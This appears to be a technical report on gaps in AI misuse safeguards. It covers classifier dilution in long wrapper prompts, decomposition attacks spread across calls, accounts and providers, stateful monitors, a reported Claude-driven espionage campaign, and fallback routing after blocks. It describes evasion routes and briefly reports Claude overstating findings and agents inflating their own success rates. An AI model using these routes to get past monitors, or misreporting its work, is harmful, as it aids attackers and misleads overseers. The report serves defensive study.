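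| Probe using single highest-scoring tokens, 20 attention heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted as a classifier | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The probe that caught every long attack also had an 82.14 percent false positive rate, so it would be useless on its own. Even the selected probe's 1.23 percent rate would block too many harmless requests on a busy service, though a cascade can send flagged requests to a second classifier before blocking anything.

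Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, cutting the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.88 to 1.34 percent. But it raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. A developer with enough computing power has to do this training only once, whereas a poorly designed probe would keep missing attacks for as long as it was in use.

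These figures also depend on each probe's threshold, which the team chose using data without long prompts. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In an alternative analysis that gave misses a fifth as much weight, the selected probe missed 9.96 percent of long attacks instead of 3.03 percent. Two providers running the same probe with different thresholds could therefore get quite different miss rates on the same wrapper's traffic.

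### How far the probe results apply to wrappers

The long prompts in the DeepMind study were synthetic and much longer than those most wrappers send. To make one, the team had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then combined that code with the request until the prompt was close to the model's limit. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about 50 times the length of OpenClaw's example. A coding agent that has loaded a large codebase might send a prompt nearly that long, but a personal assistant would not on its first message.

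The team discarded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because they overlapped with the training data, which left only 436 for testing. Many results have wide error bars, and the differences among the best probes are not statistically significant. All the attacks in the main tests concerned cybersecurity. The probes read only the input, so they could not detect an attack from a harmful answer.

Google used the findings when it added probes to the live version of Gemini. The 99 percent miss rate comes from a baseline that the team improved on, so it is not a measure of Gemini's own screening.

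Anthropic's production probe doesn't average over the whole prompt either. Its closest match in the table is the linear probe with a running average, which missed few long attacks but raised many false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the newest token makes up half of the average, so one odd token can raise the score sharply. Anthropic's probe could be steadier because it uses every layer and its scores are averaged over 16 tokens during training.

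In Anthropic's first stage, averaging alone therefore seems unlikely to cancel out a harmful passage in a wrapper's long prompt. The prompt could still change the scores of individual tokens, because a model's activations at each token depend on the text before it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites evidence that activations at the last token shift systematically as the input gets longer. A probe trained on short exchanges might then score the same sentence less accurately in a long one. Anthropic's published comparison of probes can't show whether this happens, because it has a 20,000-token cutoff.

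### Classifiers that read text

The second stage of Anthropic's cascade is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 openly available classifiers of this type, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, and found that they can also miss a short passage in a long prompt.

The researchers took short texts labelled harmful or harmless from 17 existing test sets and surrounded each with neutral text from Wikipedia, bringing the total length to between 256 and 32,768 words. With the strict settings, the classifiers caught an average of 76.0 percent of the harmful texts at 256 words, about 45 percent at 4,096 words and 25.1 percent at 32,768 words. Length had little effect on the average verdict for harmless texts. OpenClaw's example prompt would amount to roughly 12,000 words of ordinary English, so these lengths are much closer to what a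 wrapper sends than those in the DeepMind study.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled other prompts entirely with copies of the harmful text. Detection fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent over the same range of lengths, a drop of 18 points compared with 51 in the main test. Most of the loss in the main test therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text. In another test, with prompts of about 8,000 words or more, six of the classifiers caught 47.8 percent of the harmful texts when they processed the whole prompt, and 70.2 percent when the experimenters hid everything except the harmful passage and the classifier's own template.

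This affects some uses of a wrapper more than others. A one-sentence request for dangerous information is a tiny part of a long prompt, but a malicious program that an agent writes over an hour takes up a larger share, because every new file adds harmful text and the wrapper sends much of it back with the next request. An exchange classifier also reads the program as the model writes it.

Detection fell with every kind of surrounding text tested, though the kind made some difference. With computer code as the filler, six classifiers went from catching 83.7 percent of harmful texts to 49.0 percent. With real chatbot conversations, they went from 68.7 to 27.3 percent. Classifiers did slightly better when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful text than when it was unrelated, which might help with a coding agent whose whole prompt is about software.

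The classifiers also caught more harmful passages at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. OpenClaw puts the user's newest message at the end, which is fairly favourable for detection, although tool results follow it in later requests.

The classifiers differed greatly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 83.7 percent of harmful texts at first and 68.9 percent at the greatest length, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 fell from 55.5 to 7.3 percent. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one provider's classifier. A provider that sees a lot of agent traffic can also train on long prompts, which the makers of these open classifiers mostly did not do.

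One remedy is to split a long input into segments of 64 to 512 words, check each separately, and flag the whole input if any segment looks harmful. A version that set the segment size by input length restored most of the detection that six classifiers had lost, but it raised their false positive rate from 16.9 to 29.4 percent. Taking the maximum over windows involves much the same trade-off. Splitting could also separate an answer from the question that makes it dangerous, which would undo the advantage of an exchange classifier.

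A classifier can also miss text that falls beyond its length limit. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* examines a detector that compares an input's activations with those of stored examples. In one test, each input was a document followed by a question and an answer, and the detector had to check the answer against the document. A 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. Wrappers also put their own text first, so a similar limit would cut off the user's message. This is unlikely for Claude if, as Anthropic states, its classifiers check everything the model reads.

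### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests one provider's severe-harm classifier on the same harmful content sent through several wrappers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares responses to the same harmful requests with and without agent wrappers, but it measures whether the model complies, not whether a classifier blocks the requests.

A suitable experiment would use a fixed set of harmful requests and send each one in at least four ways:

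- alone, as a plain API request;
- with neutral text as long as a typical wrapper prompt;
- through Claude Code, as the first-party wrapper;
- through OpenClaw, as the third-party wrapper.

If neutral text was enough to lower the block rate, length would be the likely cause. If the rate fell by a similar amount in Claude Code and OpenClaw but not with neutral text, the cause would more likely be something agent wrappers share, such as tool descriptions or prompt layout. A lower rate in OpenClaw than in Claude Code would point to the third-party wrapper, though the experimenters would still need to find out which part was responsible.

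The runs would have to use the same model, account settings and route to the provider. They should also take place over the same few days, in case the provider updates the classifier. The experimenters should count the API's block messages and ignore the agent's own account. In Lasso's experiment, agents that graded themselves would have reported a success rate of about 42 percent when the true rate was 25 percent.

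The model's own refusals need to be counted separately from the classifier's blocks. If a wrapper makes the model refuse more often, an exchange classifier has fewer harmful answers to block, so the block rate falls even though the classifier is no worse. A wrapper that makes the model more compliant could raise the block rate by giving the classifier more harmful answers to block.

The experiment also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as ordinary security debugging. Without them, a classifier that blocked everything from OpenClaw would appear to work perfectly. The experimenters would need about 2,300 harmless requests per wrapper to distinguish a 1 percent false positive rate from a 2 percent rate.

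For the harmful requests, the number depends on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose the classifier blocks 95 percent of plain requests and the question is whether a wrapper lowers this to 90 percent, which would double the false negative rate. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

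$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.925 \times 0.075} + 0.842\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10}\right)^2}{(0.95-0.90)^2} \approx 435$$

attempts in each arm of the experiment. Here 0.925 is the average of the two block rates and 0.075 is the corresponding miss rate. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 percent would take about 8,200 attempts per arm. Lasso's experiment had 100 GPT-5.4 runs in each wrapper, spread over only 20 tasks.

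The formula assumes independent attempts, so the 435 attempts should use different requests. Repeating 87 requests five times would also produce 435 attempts, but if the repeats nearly always had the same outcome, they would add little information to the first 87.

Sending the same requests through every wrapper makes up for some of this, because each request can be compared with itself. Suppose 7 percent of the requests were blocked only in Claude Code and 2 percent only in OpenClaw. The block rates would again differ by 5 points, but about 280 requests would be enough to detect the difference. Comparing several pairs of wrappers would require more requests, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result.

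An outside researcher would need the provider's permission, because several hundred harmful requests from an ordinary account could lead the provider to restrict or close it. The provider could run a cleaner test itself by adding each wrapper's text to the prompts of recorded harmful exchanges and running the classifier on the results. The model's answer would be identical in every version, so changes in its refusals could not affect the comparison. A text classifier could be run on the edited transcripts alone. To test an activation probe, the provider would also have to run the model over each transcript, because the added text changes the activations.

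## Why judging each call separately can miss a harmful task

A long prompt with a harmful passage contains something for a classifier to detect, but when a wrapper divides a job into many calls, there may be no harmful passage in any of them. A classifier that judges each call separately can then judge every call correctly and still let a harmful task through, which is a case of displacement.

### The gap between a call and a task

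Suppose a task consists of $n$ exchanges with the model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A classifier $f$ reads one exchange and returns 1 to block it or 0 to let it pass. Harm, written $h$, is a property of the whole set. The classifier stops the task only if it returns 1 for at least one exchange, so it misses the task when

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) = \dots = f(x_n) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad h(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 1$$

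A better classifier may not help if it reads each call separately, as an example with digits shows. Each task has two calls containing one digit each, and a task breaks the rules if the digits add up to a number ending in 7. Ten of the hundred possible pairs are forbidden, such as 3 and 4, or 8 and 9. Whatever the first digit is, exactly one of the ten possible second digits completes a forbidden pair. Reading only one digit therefore gives a classifier no information about whether the pair is forbidden. It can only let everything through or block nine harmless pairs for every forbidden one. A classifier that reads both digits can identify every forbidden pair by adding them.

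Real tasks rarely split this cleanly, because the parts of a harmful project tend to share something, such as a target or a set of tools. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the general case, a "decomposition attack", as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim although no single request does.

How much of the task the classifier receives depends on what the wrapper puts in each request. A simple agent loop resends the history each time, so the last call contains most of the task. The classifier receives less context when the wrapper gives a sub-agent no information about the rest of the job, or when a summary of older messages omits details needed to understand them. The providers' own wrappers also use sub-agents and summaries in these ways.

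### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether any filter could close the gap. They define censorship as checking each string of text against a set $P$ of permissible strings and replacing any string outside $P$ with one inside it, such as a refusal. They call it semantic censorship when membership of $P$ depends on what the text means.

One of their results uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a given set, unless the set includes all behaviours or none. No filter can therefore correctly decide whether each possible program is harmful. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real ones. It also does not rule out a filter that is right about most programs.

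Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It rests on two assumptions:

- If a text is impermissible, so is any reversible re-encoding of it that the recipient can undo.
- The model can apply such a re-encoding to its output when the user asks.

Suppose some outputs are permissible and others are not. Then some impermissible text $y$ can be re-encoded as a permissible-looking text $z$. A filter that reads only $z$ cannot determine whether the recipient can decode it back into $y$. If the recipient can, $z$ is also impermissible, which contradicts the initial assumption. The filter must therefore allow everything or nothing.

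The proof is valid, but its standard is a guarantee against every possible user, and it covers only filters that read the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues exclude detectors that use a model's internal representations, and they say the strict result does not hold for methods that also read the input. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the input and its probe reads internal activations, so the proof does not show that the system must fail.

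Their argument about composition is harder to rebut. A user can request permissible pieces in separate contexts and assemble them afterwards, and a filter that reads one context at a time can't detect this, even if it reads both sides of each exchange. But the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so the risk depends on how much the user learns from the pieces. For example, a model that will output single letters can supply the parts of any forbidden text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text.

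Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a specific forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who tries to work out a forbidden answer from outputs that may all be permissible. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer beforehand, and $p_1$ the probability after collecting the model's replies. The leakage is

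$$L = p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If the replies raise the adversary's confidence from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the adversary still has almost no idea of the answer.

The paper proves that if a safeguard limits the expected leakage of any single exchange to $\varepsilon$, the expected leakage over $k$ exchanges in separate contexts is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for dependence between the replies. That term is zero if the replies are independent of one another given the adversary's prior beliefs. To guarantee a fixed limit on total leakage, the provider must therefore lower the limit for each exchange as the number of exchanges grows.

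Enforcing such a limit makes the model less useful. One safeguard that meets the limit returns the model's answer with probability $t = \varepsilon / L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the most that one answer could be expected to leak, and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose $L_{\max}$ is 1 and the provider wants to keep the total leakage over 100 exchanges below 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and the safeguard returns an answer to only 1 percent of the requests it covers, including those from honest users. A more general theorem caps how useful any safeguard with this guarantee can be, and the cap is lowest for honest users whose questions resemble the adversary's.

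A provider that can tolerate some leakage does not need to make this sacrifice. The theorem also assumes that the safeguard has no access to earlier exchanges, which is a design choice.

Experiments suggest that the problem is practical. Glukhov and colleagues found that an automated attacker that spread out its questions obtained more information on average than one that used a standard jailbreak, and triggered the filters less often. In an early experiment on combining models, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse a combination of models even if each is safe on its own.

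### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

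The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, which divided each operation into technical tasks, gave them to Claude sub-agents, tracked the attack across sessions and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the sub-agents lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. The operators also lied to the model about who they were.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the step from reconnaissance to break-in. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, which made extra work for them.

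According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which suggests that persistence led to the group's detection more than any single request did. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organisations. The company then improved its cyber classifiers and started building early detection for autonomous attacks and new techniques for investigating distributed ones.

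This is a real example of the gap, but it is weak evidence about classifiers. Anthropic does not report how many of the requests its classifiers flagged or missed. The investigators describe each task as looking legitimate, but a classifier might have scored some of them as suspicious. The operators' lies got past the model's own refusals, which are a separate layer of protection from the classifiers. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of third-party software, because the attackers' third-party framework contained Anthropic's own wrapper.

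Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the group with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They counted the attack techniques for which each account used Claude and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the way it chained techniques with little human involvement. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk ($r$ = 0.27).

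About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so the provider's own wrapper was the usual route in this sample. Accounts that used only chat, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. But the score measures how concerning the misuse was, not how well the classifiers worked, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Misuse through third-party wrappers could be rarer, or it could be harder to notice.

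### Cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the espionage group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Frameworks that reproduce much of it are now publicly available. One Chinese-speaking group, two of whose operators were undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its lead agent divided reconnaissance and other work among many sub-agents that ran in parallel, and the group saved target lists and results so that a later session could continue the work.

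Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during this period. This may be because their classifiers deterred or stopped attackers, but the models were also new or restricted for much of that time, and attackers may have preferred models with fewer safeguards.

The same pattern occurs outside hacking. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. A request for a cover letter is ordinary, and the fraud becomes apparent only from the whole series of requests.

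Distillation may be the clearest case, because one answer to an ordinary question harms nobody but millions of answers can train a competing model. According to Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic*, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, spread over more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 43,000 per account. Counting exchanges would flag accounts this busy even if every exchange looked normal, but it would also flag some legitimate customers.

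### Monitors that read more than one call

A monitor that reads several calls can add up evidence that is too weak to act on alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a detector marks 30 percent of the calls in harmful tasks as slightly suspicious, and 10 percent of the calls in harmless ones. If the provider blocked every slightly suspicious call, it would interrupt 88 percent of harmless 20-call tasks, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. If it flagged only tasks with at least 6 suspicious calls out of 20, it would catch 58 percent of the harmful tasks and flag 1.1 percent of the harmless ones. With 40 calls and a threshold of 10, it would catch 80 percent and flag 0.5 percent. This assumes the calls are independent and, more importantly, that the provider knows which calls belong to the same task.

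The problem is easiest when a task is split up within one conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, some of which contained harmful tasks split into three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on the split tasks, which means they would score a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one 95 percent of the time.

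Their timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until the action that completes the overall goal. One example window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag before the window interrupts work that is still harmless, and a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm. Every monitor timed its flags poorly on the split tasks, so an AUC of 0.95 overstates how useful they are for live blocking.

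The test also allowed monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, so a provider would have to make these monitors flag far less often, and they would then catch fewer harmful tasks. The test is also limited because a language model simulated both the agent and its tools.

Giving a monitor more history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it.

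A provider needs some form of memory to connect separate conversations. Brown and colleagues propose a "stateful" defence that keeps a buffer of each user's past requests and responses and blocks the user once enough evidence accumulates. The defence requires a stable account or identifier, and they acknowledge that an attacker may try to avoid it by changing accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. It handles each request as follows:

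1. A standard monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system compares these numbers with the centres of existing clusters of related requests. It adds the request to the clusters it resembles, or starts a new one.
4. If the request itself scores high, or if a cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

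Comparing each request with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99 percent of requests never reach the slow final step, so they take almost no extra time.

To test the monitor, the team hid simulated attacks in a stream of harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents. Each attack split a hacking exercise among agents in separate accounts. The team compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but judged each context alone.

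| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Memory clearly helps, and the monitor with memory also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. In the formal argument, the standard monitor can miss every attack because every $f(x_i)$ can be 0, but in practice it did surprisingly well. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, and with many requests, at least one usually looked suspicious.

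False alarms are the bigger obstacle. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a monitor that refuses 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations would refuse about 400 of them. On a real service, probably well below 1 in 100 conversations are harmful, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the amount of harmless traffic grew. A provider could have people review flagged conversations instead of refusing them, but that would be slower.

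Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in different clusters, and that ambiguous old requests could remain in memory and cause false alarms. The team addressed both weaknesses in the final design. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even when they changed accounts. More text within a single conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

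### Offline review

A provider can also look for patterns afterward, running comparisons that take hours and would be too slow for live traffic. Human investigators can follow leads from one account to another, and a single blocked call may be enough to start an investigation. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in a country where it does not offer Claude.

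This weakens the formal argument somewhat, because a classifier that catches one call in a hundred can still lead reviewers to the other ninety-nine. But review is slow, and the espionage group had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic mapped its campaign. The reseller was back within days of its ban, and its customers' work had already passed through a channel on which Anthropic keeps no data, so reviewers have less to read.

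The accuracy of offline review is also hard to measure, because Anthropic's threat reports describe the operations its investigators found and don't count the ones they missed. The company could estimate its false negative rate by planting simulated campaigns in its own logs, much as Brown and colleagues did with their stream. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals for multistep autonomous activity, while its most capable models already block prohibited requests one at a time.

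### Calls spread over accounts and providers

Monitors that track each user separately fail when a task is spread over several accounts, and stolen credentials make the problem worse. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on other customers' API keys, so its requests were mixed with the owners' legitimate traffic. Clustering by content can still connect such requests if they resemble each other.

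No monitor of this kind works across companies. Suppose one provider receives the exchanges in set $A$ and another receives those in set $B$. Even with perfect monitors, the providers can calculate only $h(A)$ and $h(B)$, and both may be 0 when $h(A \cup B)$ is 1. The reseller platform split work between providers in this way. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. A model on the user's own computer creates the same blind spot, because no provider receives the exchanges that model handles.

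The wrapper is the only component that always has access to the whole task, because it divides up the work and combines the results. A monitor inside the wrapper could therefore calculate $h$ on the whole task, but an operator who intends harm can remove the monitor. Providers can also share what they know with each other. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners, but the sharing it describes happens after an investigation and would not stop a task in progress.

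## What happens after a block: retries and fallback models

When a provider's classifier blocks a call, the wrapper can stop, change the conversation, or send the same request to another model, possibly one from another company. The block offers little protection if an equally capable model then fulfills the request.

### What the wrapper receives

According to Anthropic, a blocked Claude request returns status 200, the web's code for success, rather than an error, with a field called `stop_reason` set to "refusal". A second field normally gives the policy category and a short explanation. The message is empty if the block comes before any output. If the block comes partway through, the wrapper has only part of an answer, which Anthropic advises developers to treat as incomplete.

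| Category | What the classifier suspects | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing a competing AI model | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | A breach of another part of the usage policy | No |

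Because the status code indicates success, software that checks only for failed requests misses the block. Many agent loops end when the model returns a reply without a tool call, so a wrapper that doesn't check for refusals might treat the empty message as the end of the job. A block partway through a reply can also cut off a tool call, leaving an incomplete command that the wrapper cannot run.

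A wrapper can respond only to blocks that the provider reports, and one of Fable 5's safeguards was originally silent. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to weaken answers to requests that appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Flagged requests would instead fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A silent safeguard is harder to work around because it gives no signal to try another model, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell whether an answer was weakened.

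### Stopping, resetting or trying again

Resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another block, because the refused content is still in the history. Anthropic therefore tells developers who stay with that model to reset the context first, by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the block or by clearing the whole history. A reset is a small nuisance in a chat, but in a long agent run it can erase the record of hours of work, and the triggering text may have come from a file the agent opened.

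Being able to rephrase a blocked request also helps people who test many wordings until one passes. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, requests blocked before any output were free. Anthropic now charges for these early blocks in three of the five categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to circumvent its safeguards. It chose the categories in which it measures few false positives. Early blocks for cyber harm remain free, presumably because too many honest developers would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes.

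The charge for a blocked request depends on the length of the prompt. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 412 tokens costs about 0.4 cents. A request as long as OpenClaw's example prompt, roughly 17,600 tokens, costs about 18 cents if none of it is cached. Ten thousand blocked attempts would cost about $41 as short requests and $1,760 through the wrapper. That expense would hardly stop a well-funded attacker, but every attempt also counts against the account's rate limit.

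### Falling back to another Claude model

For most blocks, Anthropic recommends sending the request to a different Claude model. The simplest way is server-side fallback, which a developer turns on by adding a parameter to each request. The developer can accept Anthropic's default fallback model or name up to three models in order of preference.

When the cyber classifier blocks a wrapper's request to Fable 5, the API runs the same request on the fallback model, where it may be refused again. If the fallback model answers, the response includes that model's name and marks where it took over. If every model in the chain refuses, the wrapper receives the last refusal. Developers can choose only fallback models that Anthropic permits for the requested model. The switch happens only after a classifier block, not when a server is overloaded. Anthropic recommends no fallback for `reasoning_extraction`,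 so that refusal stands under the default setting.

In client-side fallback, the wrapper sends the second request itself, using either Anthropic's software kit or its own code. Third-party wrappers can also use server-side fallback. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, offers it as an option but ignores that option on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

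For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests that allow fallback straight to the model that answered. This is meant to save the cost of an attempt that the classifier would predictably block. Anthropic stores the model's name and a hash of the conversation's opening (a short code computed from the text), but not the messages. The routing isn't guaranteed, so developers must expect the API to try the original model again at any time. It also prolongs the effect of a false alarm, because an agent that triggers one early may continue on the weaker model after moving to an unrelated step.

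Each sub-agent falls back separately. Bricken and colleagues explain that if one sub-agent in Claude Code is blocked, it switches to Opus while the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. A wrapper has to configure fallback for each sub-agent's calls because sub-agents don't inherit the main agent's setting.

### Why a less capable model can take over safely

Approved fallback need not weaken protection, because Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to what that model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give a malicious user less help. That user could have sent the request to Opus 5 directly, so the fallback saves them a step but gives them no new access.

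The dispute over Fable 5's export controls provides some evidence for this reasoning. Anthropic gave other models the tasks that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, including one exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. For requests like these, near the edge of what the classifiers block, a weaker model's answer adds no danger beyond what that model already posed.

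The argument depends on a real gap in dangerous capability, and published tests give little evidence of how large that gap is. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the classifiers prevented any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but it ran those tests with fallback turned off. A user with fallback on would get whatever help Opus 4.8 could give on the same tasks, unless that model's own safeguards blocked the requests.

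If a wrapper splits work among sub-agents and only the blocked part moves to Opus, Fable 5 can still plan the project and complete the parts that look harmless. The result may be better than Opus could produce alone. But Anthropic provides both models, so it can still connect the blocked call with the rest of the work.

### How OpenAI's approach changed

In early 2026 OpenAI also sent suspicious requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy on severe risks. When automated monitors detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, Codex rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such work. The request logs showed the switch. Many of these checks initially applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the stronger model by joining Trusted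 Access for Cyber, a programme that checks users' identities. OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests, which would keep one false alarm from affecting a user's unrelated work.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced an extra automated check that could delay an answer. In June, it let Codex users choose to retry a delayed request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check. OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling the user. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only two outcomes. After the check, the product either returns the answer or withholds it.

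For GPT-6 models on the API, OpenAI documents errors and restrictions instead of rerouting. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity. If a customer's traffic crosses certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access and return a `cyber_policy` error. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can also receive that error for a single suspicious request, even partway through an answer. Because OpenAI applies separate safeguards to Codex, its own coding tool, a suspicious task may get a different response there than in a third-party wrapper that calls the API.

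GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 with a Critical rating, also has a stricter mode. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Those users can still use Astra for other tasks, so a false alarm should disrupt their work less than a switch to a weaker model would. But this protection relies partly on the model's refusals, and a successful jailbreak would expose Astra's full capability rather than only that of a weaker fallback model.

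### When the wrapper switches providers

Wrappers often reach models through a gateway, software that gives an application a single interface to many providers. Gateways offer fallback, a switch to another model when a request fails, mainly to keep applications running during outages, but a safety block can also trigger it.

OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, lets developers list models in order of preference. Its *Model Fallbacks* explains that any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger the next model by default. One sample chain starts with Claude Sonnet and ends with MythoMax L2 13B, a small open-weight model. Developers have to set up this kind of fallback themselves because, as OpenRouter explains elsewhere, it changes which model answers. OpenRouter also accepts a parameter called `fallbacks`, in the same format as Anthropic's, but does the routing itself, so code written for Anthropic's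 approved fallback might run unchanged through OpenRouter but follow different rules.

LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* documents a separate fallback setting for content-policy errors and presents it as a way to switch providers. Its example switches from an OpenAI model on Azure to Claude Opus 5. A Claude block arrives as a successful response, so it would trigger this setting only if LiteLLM first converted it into an error. OpenAI's `cyber_policy` response is already an error and needs no conversion. LiteLLM's logs record the model originally requested and the number of fallback attempts, so a company running the gateway can find out afterwards which requests changed models.

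The second provider's classifier evaluates the conversation with no record that the first provider's classifier just blocked it. The second provider may also receive less of the context, because it can't read reasoning that the first provider encrypted. LiteLLM removes that reasoning, so the new model has to start its reasoning again.

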